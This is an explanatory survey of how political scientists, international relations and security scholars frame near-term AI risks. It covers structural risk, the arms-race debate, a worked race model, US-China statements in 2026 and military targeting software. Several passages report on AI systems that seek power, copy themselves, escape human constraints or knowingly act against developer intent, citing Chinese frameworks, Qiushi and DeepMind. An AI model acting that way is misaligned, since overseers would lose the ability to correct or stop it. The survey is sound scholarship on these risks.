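# How Social Scientists and Security Scholars Frame Near-Term AI Risks, and the Governance Tools They Favour

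## Who these scholars are and what they mean by near-term risk

Near-term AI risk is the risk of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems that exist now or that people expect within a few years. It includes fraud with cloned voices, a military strike on the wrong building after a software error, and the loss of clerical jobs. Computer scientists study these harms, and so do political scientists, economists, international relations scholars and security specialists, who mostly trace them to institutions, incentives and human decisions.

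A framing is a choice of what counts as the problem, its cause and its remedy. For example, after a death at a road junction, a police officer may blame a speeding driver, a mechanic may blame worn brakes, and a town planner may blame a road so wide and straight that everybody speeds on it. All three may be right, but the officer will ask for a prosecution, the mechanic for a recall, and the planner for a new junction.

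Most of the work comes from four fields, which differ in their unit of analysis, meaning whose behaviour they try to explain. Political scientists study voters, parties and public agencies, so they ask whether a chatbot changes votes or how a welfare office treats claimants once software ranks them. International relations scholars study rivalry and cooperation between states, which have no government above them. Security studies overlaps with international relations but focuses more on militaries, their weapons and their chains of command. Political economists study firms, workers and the governments that tax and regulate them. Many scholars publish in several of these fields, but their unit of analysis still affects which risks they notice first. Someone who studies states will notice an arms race well before a biased hiring tool.

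### The basic terms

Analysts used to divide the dangers of AI into misuse and accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added a third category, structural risk. Misuse risk is harm from people who use AI for harmful ends, such as a caller who imitates a grandchild's voice to ask for money. Accident risk is harm from AI that behaves in ways its makers or users did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Structural risk arises from the incentives and institutions around AI, without any one culprit or malfunction. Similarly, when the front row at a concert stands up for a better view, everyone behind has to stand too, and nobody sees any better than before. One AI example that Zwetsloot and Dafoe give is that AI could erode privacy by making personal data easier to collect and sell.

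Accident risk covers a wide range of failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses a similar three-way division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its malfunctions category includes both everyday unreliability and loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to matter, according to a summary of the assessment by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

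Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Setting targets for people involves a similar difficulty. For example, a call centre that pays staff by the number of calls they finish will get short calls and unsolved problems. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A familiar example is a very large asteroid hitting Earth.

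The remaining terms come mostly from security studies, economics and arms control.

| Term | Meaning | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|
| Security dilemma | A situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond in kind | One household puts up a high fence and a camera, and the uneasy neighbours buy a guard dog |
| Strategic stability | A condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to build up arms | Two shops that could ruin each other in a price war leave their prices alone |
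| Automation bias | The human tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny | A driver follows the satnav into a flooded lane |
| Decision-support system | Software that gives predictions or recommendations to a human who makes the final decision | A credit score on a loan officer's screen |
| Confidence-building measure | A step short of a treaty, such as notification or a hotline, that reduces the chance of misreading a rival | A family warns the street before it lets off fireworks |
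| Red line | A use of AI that the law should prohibit whatever its benefits | A school forbids phones in exams, even to check the time |
| Compute | The computing power that developers use to train and run AI models | A phone can sort its owner's photos, but a large chatbot needs a data centre |
| General-purpose technology | A technology that spreads through most sectors and changes how they work | Electricity, in the kitchen as much as in the factory |

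### How these fields came to study AI

Baele and Bukhari, in *Charting AI IR*, date the first attempts to study AI in international relations to the early 1990s and note that these were much broader than the work on warfare that now dominates. By the 2000s, according to Bode's 2024 review, *AI Technologies and International Relations*, scholars had settled on war in a narrow sense, and above all on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without further human action once activated. Interest grew through the 2010s and rose sharply in the 2020s, with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 adding to debates already under way. Research on military AI also widened to include decision-support systems, because armed forces wanted software that could sort data and suggest a course of action as well as software that could fire weapons.

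Bode finds four main themes in the literature. Scholars in strategic studies raise the largest questions about power. They ask whether a lead in AI will shift the balance between states, particularly the United States and China, and whether competition for that lead will weaken strategic stability. They rely heavily on the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis set out in 1978. Burton's *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines* treats it as a useful starting point. But several strategic studies scholars who specialize in military innovation doubt that AI gives armies as much of an advantage as their colleagues suppose.

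Governance is another main theme. Almost every large international organisation now has an AI initiative, but Bode points out that these have mostly produced loosely worded statements and guidelines. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, for instance, recommends that AI systems pose no unreasonable risk to safety, without specifying which risks are reasonable. Work on disinformation deals mainly with campaigns by foreign states, especially Russia, and with deepfakes, the realistic but false recordings that AI can now produce cheaply. The ethics literature covers which tasks people may hand over to a machine, especially in war, and how doing so affects human choice.

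Scholars are beginning to question three of the field's habits. Some want to stop treating technology as either a neutral tool or a force with its own momentum, and to study how politics shapes its design. Others object to the phrase "AI arms race" because they think it hides the room for cooperation and may itself raise tension. The third habit is treating great powers as the main actors and giving much less attention to technology companies and the countries of the Global South. Yet company staff sit on the panels that advise governments, and where no binding rules exist, the people who design and use the systems set the working standards. International relations scholars have written about private authority since the late 1990s, so they have concepts for this, but the companies now have more influence.

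*AI IR* (Baele, Bukhari and colleagues, 2024), a forum of linked short essays by seven contributors, examines the grander claims about an AI revolution in world politics, covering warfare, international law and norms, and strategy. In their introduction, Baele and Bukhari conclude that AI has so far deepened existing gaps and rivalries more than it has disrupted them, because the states and companies best placed to profit from it are already dominant.

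One essay in the forum comes close to stating the shared view of this whole body of work. Christopher Whyte, Scott Cuomo and Benjamin Jensen argue that the forces most likely to turn AI into geopolitical change are "sociological and institutional, not technological". They draw on the study of cyber conflict, where early writers reasoned from the properties of the internet and emphasized how hard it was to trace an attacker. Tracing later proved possible far more often than those writers had assumed. Few experts saw online information warfare coming until after Russia's campaign of 2014–16 against the American political process, because they focused on network attacks and it grew out of changes in society and commerce. This is a persuasive warning about method but weaker evidence about AI, which may not follow the course of the internet, and the three scholars themselves say that much of the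 field's reasoning rests on logic and not yet on data.

Political science took longer to engage with AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained in 2019 that social scientists, with exceptions mainly in economics, had been slow to pay attention to it. Farrell (2025) still wrote in *AI as Governance* that political scientists had "remarkably little to say" about AI. He suspected that its technical complexity and the argument over whether machines would match or replace human intelligence had put them off. He proposed studying AI alongside markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which all make complicated human relations manageable but lose some information in the process.

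The American Political Science Association (2026) created a presidential task force on AI in the autumn of 2025, led by Taeku Lee, Nathaniel Persily and Joshua Tucker. Persily and Tucker had edited a book on social media and democracy in 2020, and Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?* (2026) presents the task force's report as its successor, with a much wider scope. The editors put the report's draft chapters online in May 2026, months before the finished book, because they feared that the subject would change too much before it was printed.

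*Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science* (Persily and Tucker, 2026) is a report with twelve chapters by close to 60 scholars. They cover elections and public opinion, public administration, national security, the labour market, race and gender, political theory, and the discipline's own research and teaching. Four concerns recur across the chapters: the unprecedented power of a few AI corporations, model outputs that nobody can explain or reproduce, bias, and the lack of agreed benchmarks for evaluation. Political scientists face the last three in their own research as well as in public life, since many now use AI as a research tool. Loss of control is not among the four, though the introductory chapter, *Introduction* (2026), mentions an epilogue on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, whose rapid arrival raised questions that the discipline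 had yet to answer. The final volume (American Political Science Association, 2027) is due in January. According to its publisher, its central argument is that regulation, institutions and political choices shape AI's political impact, rather than technical capability alone.

### Why "near-term" is a contested label

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that people who call an issue "near-term" may mean any of four things: that it involves today's AI rather than something far more advanced, that its effects will come soon, that researchers understand it fairly well, or that the stakes are moderate. These need not go together. A biased algorithm in use today could entrench an inequality for generations, so an issue that involves today's AI can still have long-term effects.

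The muddle has sidetracked at least one debate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on such AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and feasible, and that the talk of two camps kept them from arguing about that.

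Events since 2020 have made the label "near-term" harder to use. Many near-term harms are already happening. Bengio and colleagues describe scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images made with AI as well documented, although systematic figures on how common they are remain scarce. They also cite AI companies' own analyses of cyberattacks in which state-associated groups used AI tools. Meanwhile, some forecasts now put very advanced AI only a few years away. Bengio and colleagues think that progress could plausibly slow by 2030, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. If it accelerates, much of what the literature of 2020 called "long-term" would arrive within the period that a normal government plan covers.

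Scholars of near-term risk also consider large harms. The American Political Science Association's *International Politics of AI*, a 2025 research group of political scientists, named biological and cyber weapons in the hands of non-state actors among the most pressing concerns for states. It also raised the more speculative prospect of a drastic reordering of the world's economy and military power. "Near-term" is therefore best read as describing which AI systems are at issue, and it implies nothing about how bad the harm could be.

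### The contrast with alignment research, and those who do both

Alignment researchers focus on the AI system itself, and trace the worst risks to systems that pursue goals nobody intended and that people may be unable to stop. Social scientists look first at whoever builds, buys and deploys the system. Some reject the alignment researchers' view outright. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call it a "category error" to think that large models are on their way to becoming self-motivated agents.

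A fair number of people belong to both groups. Prunkl, who criticised talk of two camps in 2020, is now one of the two lead writers of the *International AI Safety Report*. Its senior advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu and two computer scientists who have warned of extinction, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton.

Dafoe's career is the clearest case. The Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* records that he was a professor at Yale until 2016, where he studied peace between great powers and how reputation and honour help start wars. He then founded the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, where the economist Anton Korinek and the international relations scholar Robert Trager also spent time. He later moved to Google DeepMind, where his team tests the company's most capable models for dangerous abilities. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he still reasoned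 like a scholar of rivalry, saying that technology only opens a door and that military and economic competition pushes everyone through it. Yet he explained his move to the company by saying that, at turning points in history, a great deal depends on which individuals are involved and what ideas they bring.

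## Incentives and rivalry between states as sources of risk

Competition between governments that answer to no higher authority is the best-known case of incentives producing harm that none of the parties wants. Political scientists applied this idea to AI and called it structural risk, a category that Zwetsloot and Dafoe added to misuse and accident in 2019. People still disagree about whether the category is useful and how intense the rivalry over AI is.

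### What misuse and accident leave out

"Accident" entered AI safety with a fairly narrow meaning. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues used it for unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems, for instance when designers specify the wrong objective. They wanted to discuss such failures without invoking superintelligent machines, which they thought led to needless speculation. Together, the terms "accident" and "misuse" let analysts sort harms by whether somebody intended them.

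Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that the terms "misuse" and "accident" draw attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved. Remedies then tend to target that step too. Governments punish culprits and restrict dangerous tools, and professional bodies write ethical guidelines for engineers. Often the chain is much longer, and somebody could have broken it at many earlier points.

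Their historical example is the First World War. European armies planned to mobilise by rail, and because the timetables interlocked, a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped to turn a crisis among mostly defensive governments into a general war, though historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as designed, so a scheme that covers only misuse and accidents would leave out any part they played in causing the war.

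The test behind the example is whether a change in one agent's behaviour would greatly reduce the danger. It would if a malicious person who might misuse the technology had better motives or no access to it, or if an engineer who might cause an accident were more patient or competent. A risk is structural when it would stay much the same after such a change, because others face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

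Technology can make conflict more likely by changing states' incentives. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. AI could help a state collect and process enough data to find missiles and submarines that used to be safe. A government that feared for its weapons would then feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it did not want war. AI would have raised the risk even if the fighting itself involved no AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. They see a similar pressure in computer security, where many analysts worry that AI will help attackers more than defenders and so give states more reason to break into each other's networks in advance.

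Incentives also change how people build and use the technology. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car, whose vision system commentators had first blamed, had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. More engineers, or better ones, might have helped, but the pressure to take the risk would have remained.

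Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can relieve competitive pressure with rules that bind every competitor at once, though regulators often lack money and skill. Nobody has that authority over rival countries. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, knew that autonomous weapons could have accidents, but he still expected the United States to adopt them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed.

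Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore favour international norms and institutions, but acknowledge the difficulty. States would have to agree on what the problem is and where to draw the lines, and they would need ways to monitor compliance and punish violations. Even then, success would not be certain. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take some hope from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, and from the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In both cases, leaders who saw each other as competitors recognised that they shared a risk.

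### Disputes over the word "structural"

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the computer scientist David Krueger (2023) argues that people should stop dividing AI risk into accident and misuse. He describes most of the existential risk from AI as structural, like climate change. He thinks "accident" makes a catastrophe sound unforeseeable, when the people involved should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. "Misuse" suggests someone who intends harm, but he believes almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

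Much of the resistance came from people who liked the word "accident". Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time. He also found the word useful with newcomers, who tend to assume that any scenario in which AI kills everyone must involve somebody who wanted that. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought the word "structural" was what excused people, since it implies that no particular person or company was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but still worried that talk of accidents suggests the solution is for developers to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful.

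Byrnes, who defends one of the two terms, concedes that "accident" and "misuse" do not cover every case. If two countries fight a war with very advanced AI on both sides, and humanity dies in the crossfire, he would call that neither an accident nor misuse.

A harder objection is that "structural" just renames events that already have a name. If accidents include negligence under commercial pressure, the Uber crash was an accident and needs no further label. Whittlestone and a colleague accept the overlap in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. They treat structure primarily as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. If so, it makes little sense to ask, as Krueger does, what share of AI risk is structural. A better question is how far a particular risk would fall if the incentives changed.

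One of the post's two authors later doubted even this idea, writing in the comments that it now mostly introduced an "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". Things go wrong because of bad intent, incompetence or incentives, usually in some mixture, and it may be enough to remember all three. A commenter suggested borrowing a scale from law, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to accidents that nobody could have expected. That scale would work well for grading blame, but it would not help much to explain how sensible decisions added up to a disaster in the case of the railway timetables.

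Kyle Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2025) tries to define the category more precisely by separating social conditions that make AI systems more dangerous, effects of AI systems on society, and feedback loops between the two. The loops are the useful addition. For example, rivalry can lead a state to deploy a system in haste, and its rivals may then rush even more when they see it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, sorts the risks of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, by the kind of remedy each one needs. In misuse the user is the adversary, and in misalignment the AI system is, because it does things it knows its developer did not intend. Mistakes are honest errors, such as an AI agent overloading a power line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural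 risks arise from interactions among many agents, with no single one at fault.

This is tidier than the 2019 version, but it probably excludes the Uber crash, in which particular engineers made a bad decision. The DeepMind researchers then focus on misuse and misalignment, partly because structural risks form a much bigger category and often need a separate solution for each case. That is reasonable in a technical paper, but it leaves structural risks for others to address. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that analysts who treat the technical problems in isolation from their social setting tend to overlook that a well-aligned system, one that reliably does what it is told, could also be more useful to people with bad aims.

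I would not try to count structural risks, but it is still useful to ask whether the danger would fall if one company or one government behaved better. When the danger comes from rivalry between states, it often would not fall by much.

### The security dilemma and the temptation to skip tests

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre (2021) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applies Jervis's security dilemma to military AI. He takes up the political scientist Charles Glaser's question of why it is bad to make a rival less secure. Sometimes it is not, since a weaker rival may be easier to deter. But if the rival responds, both states may spend heavily and end up with the same balance of power as before.

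Rivalry between states may also make war worse. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared France's work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much. Scharre worries that AI could similarly make war worse by speeding up combat until commanders lose control of it.

In a civilian example from September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. HotNews.ro's *China a făcut deja pregătiri inițiale pentru scenariul scăpării AI* cites Reuters for this report. A model that finds software flaws can help its owner repair them or break into someone else's network, and an official in Beijing cannot easily tell which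 use the Americans intend.

China's own defences raise a similar difficulty, because other states may see them as a new danger. Chinese developers promote open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, partly because security teams can inspect and adapt them for defence. But attackers can also modify these models and pass them on with little oversight.

Rivalry can also tempt states to field systems before testing them properly, which Scharre calls a "race to the bottom" on safety. His main evidence is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. Under time pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, and that effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

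The Osprey story shows that armed forces sometimes skip tests and that people die as a result. It is weaker evidence about rivalry, because the programme's manager described pressure from a funding deadline, not from a foreign competitor. If anything, it suggests that institutions can cause the problem on their own. Military institutions also tolerate considerable danger in ordinary times. Accidents accounted for nearly 32% of deaths among American service members between 2006 and 2020.

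Scharre acknowledges that commanders also have an incentive to be cautious, because they want weapons that work and that they can control. Military procurement is also notoriously slow, but he doubts that this offers much protection, since a programme can move slowly through one stage and rush the next. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first concept to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

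Organisations can also lose sight of the risks they are taking. Scharre cites the 1986 explosion of the Space Shuttle Challenger as a case where institutional pressures distorted people's perception of danger. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) extends this idea to AI developers, arguing that a company can complete every test and review its safety policy requires and still drift towards failure, without malice or negligence, because the same pressures affect the tests and reviews too. The argument relies on a comparison with three historical disasters, so it is better at showing how such drift could happen than how likely it is.

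### Whether there is an AI arms race

In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that autonomous weapons would make a global arms race virtually inevitable. The phrase "AI arms race" has since become popular among both those who want to stop military AI and those who want to buy more of it, but Scharre thinks the phrase is inaccurate.

He relies on Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which two or more roughly comparable states increase their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time because of their rivalry, not for domestic reasons. Military budgets historically grew by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 or 25%. The United States and China arguably qualify as comparable rivals. But one estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion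 in 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of over $700 billion. To raise that budget's growth from 5% to 10% through AI alone, the Pentagon would have had to add $35 billion in a single year, seven times what it was then spending on AI.

Private investment is far larger, but most of it does not go into weapons, so counting it makes the word "arms" harder to justify. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), adds that there are so many ways to measure who leads, from research budgets to business adoption, that a careful choice of measures can support almost any story.

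I find Scharre more persuasive about 2020 than about 2026. His spending figure is six years old, and somebody would need to recalculate it with current budgets. The boundary between civilian and military AI has also become harder to draw. Private companies make the models that worry China's security minister, so those models would hardly show up in a count of weapons spending. Scharre notes that scholars use other thresholds for an arms race, and that some give no number. He also allows for a looser sense of the term, borrowed from biology, in which military rivals keep getting faster, like predator and prey, without either getting ahead.

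The label matters because people act on it. In an earlier essay, which CNAS (2019) summarises, Scharre argued that the real danger for each country was that everyone would believe in a race and rush to deploy unsafe systems, not that the country would fall behind. He advised American officials to avoid the label, invest in testing and be open about how they test, so that rivals would feel less need to hurry.

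Few people in Washington took the advice, and some had commercial reasons not to. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, telling Trump that America had to win "the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen used the threat of Chinese dominance to argue against safety regulation. Wang and Andreessen were hardly neutral judges of how close the race was, since they stood to profit from their claims, though the claims could still be true.

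### Ding on spreading the technology

Even if states are in a race, it is not obvious what counts as winning. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that most people wrongly judge the race by who makes the breakthrough, rather than by who gets it into use across the economy.

In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding explains that technologies have an impact only when they reach their potential users, and that a general-purpose technology has potential users in nearly every sector. A country can therefore invent such a technology and gain little from it if its factories, hospitals and farms are slow to adopt it. According to Ding, a broad supply of people with ordinary engineering skills matters more than a small number of brilliant laboratories.

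Britain's industrial revolution is one of Ding's main cases. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he argues that Britain industrialised faster than France or the Netherlands because iron machine-making and mechanisation spread through its whole economy. That spread was much slower than the growth of cotton textiles, the new industry that histories tend to emphasise. The shift in world manufacturing was large and took more than a century. Scharre reports that Europe's share of output rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62% by 1900, while China's fell from about a third to 6%.

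The Wire China, which interviewed Ding about the book, reports that he thinks the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies and that political leaders are fixating on the wrong things. If he is right, a lead of a few months in the laboratory matters much less than talk of a race implies, and a government loses little by taking time to test a system. Testing might even speed up adoption, since banks and hospitals are slow to take up software they cannot trust.

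Ding's theory may not hold for AI, which, unlike the steam engine, could help design its own successors. If AI systems take over much of AI research, a small lead could grow instead of fading, and coming first might matter a great deal. Bengio and colleagues considered this kind of acceleration plausible by 2030. Ding's evidence comes from a handful of industrial revolutions in which nothing like it happened, so it is not enough to establish whether his theory would hold in that case.

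### A worked example of a race

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these disagreements affect what a state should do. Two states are developing the same technology, and each chooses to be careful or fast. The winner gets a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one is fast, it has an 80% chance. If there is an accident, each state loses L, whoever caused it. The chance of an accident is zero if neither state is fast, 10% if one is, and 20% if both are.

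A state's expected payoff is its chance of winning times 100, minus the chance of an accident times L.

| Choices | Expected payoff | If L = 100 | If L = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 each | 50 each | 50 each |
| One fast, one careful | Fast state: 80 − 0.1L; careful state: 20 − 0.1L | Fast state: 70; careful state: 10 | Fast state: 40; careful state: −20 |
| Both fast | 50 − 0.2L each | 30 each | −30 each |

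If the rival is careful, a state gets 80 − 0.1L by being fast and 50 by being careful. If the rival is fast, the state gets 50 − 0.2L by being fast and 20 − 0.1L by being careful. In both cases, the gain from being fast rather than careful is 30 − 0.1L. So whatever its rival does, the state does better by being fast if L is below 300 and by being careful if L is above 300. At exactly 300, the choice makes no difference.

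When L is 100, both states go fast and get 30 each, though they would get 50 each if both were careful. A state that slowed down alone would get only 10, so neither does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When L is 400, the dilemma disappears because each state does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. It gets 50 instead of 40 if the rival is careful, and −20 instead of −30 if the rival goes fast.

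There is only one prize, so speed adds the risk of an accident without increasing the two states' combined gain. Both would be better off if both were careful whenever L is above zero, but self-interest makes them careful only when L is above 300. When L is between 0 and 300, both would benefit from an agreement to be careful, but each would be tempted to break it.

Governments' beliefs about the loss from an accident, L, matter as much as its true size. If L is 400 but both governments think it is 100, both go fast and each has an expected payoff of −30. In the model's terms, alignment researchers who warn of catastrophe are saying that L is very large. If they could convince both governments, the two states would slow down out of self-interest, without a treaty.

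The threshold also depends on the other assumptions. If Ding is right and coming first is worth only 50, the threshold falls to 150. Some people also doubt that being careful slows a state much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules affect the race too little to matter, and that the effect may not even be negative. If a lone fast state won with a probability of 55% instead of 80%, the threshold would fall to 50, and speed would be worthwhile only if accidents were trivial.

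The model's states choose once, at the same moment, and cannot check on each other. Real governments deal with each other for decades and can punish a rival that cheats, though the threat of punishment is weaker if one victory could be final. The model also omits companies, which make most of the actual choices about speed and may bear only a small part of L, and third countries, which could suffer from an accident without having had a chance at the prize. It assumes, unrealistically, that careful development is perfectly safe.

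### How American and Chinese officials spoke in late 2026

American officials have mostly emphasised what the winner of the AI race stands to gain. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contained more than 90 measures, and its coordinator, David Sacks, said that the United States had to win the race to remain the leading economic and military power. An executive order that November compared the task to the Manhattan Project. When a reporter asked Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he answered, "Whoever wins AI wins." Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, collects these statements.

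Later that month Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The channel is a confidence-building measure of the kind Scharre had recommended five years earlier. But Trump did not change his view of the race. He told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

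At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but also that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The next day he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be or when they would apply.

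The only specific commitment came from the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and to rule out autonomous AI for major military actions. In the Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control.

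Chinese officials have written about the possibility of losing control of AI since 2024. That September, a safety framework drafted under the country's internet regulator said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power on its own, and so compete with humans for control. The regulator expanded the framework in 2025. A third version, in September 2026, warned that AI had shown a self-accelerating trend that could exceed human control, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

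Yet the same column reports that Beijing dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks". In a race, even the risks of advanced AI can become a reason to catch up. Xi has publicly complained about who gets to take part, saying in July 2026 that AI should not be a "solo performance by a single country". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this remark with Trump's claims to leadership.

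The strongest Chinese statement appeared on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance") begins with familiar dangers such as forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military software that leaves less time for decisions. Qing Yuan then warns, much as an alignment researcher might, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability) AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026).

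Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Jacques Thibodeau (2026) repeats this judgement in *Trump on superintelligence*, but cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for anyone to slow down.

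The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, and most of the rest concerns institutions and rivalry. Qing Yuan complains that negotiations over international standards take years while the technology changes constantly, and that the many forums on AI governance barely coordinate. Qing Yuan also criticises unnamed countries for imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. In Qing Yuan's view, these moves have damaged trust between the great powers and made it harder for them to cooperate on military AI or assess risks together.

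Qing Yuan also wants states to oppose any country that puts its own security above that of others. This is close to Jervis's point about the security dilemma, but Qing Yuan uses it as an accusation. Qing Yuan proposes that states build trust by cooperating first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Such cooperation is easier to start because, at first, neither side in the AI race would have to slow down or show the other how it tests its most capable models.

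## Military AI: faster decisions, misplaced trust and escalation

Armed forces are already using AI to choose targets. Security scholars who study this worry mainly about how people and organisations use the software, and much less about AI acting against its owners. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, calls it a myth that the main risks of military AI lie in the technology itself.

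In 2003 American Patriot missile systems killed three people in two incidents. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame a failure of automatic tracking and identification and an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. Better software might have prevented these accidents. The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

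### Targeting software in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Most AI systems that armies now use for targeting are decision-support systems, which search intelligence data and recommend what to strike. Israel has used two, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. According to one account, quoted in the discussion on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign, and many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

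Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that targets were approved within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders would accept. That would place responsibility higher up the chain of command, but the results would be no better. If each recommendation were 90% likely to be right (an invented figure), a commander who accepted 37,000 of them should expect about 3,700 mistakes, however carefully the operators followed the rules.

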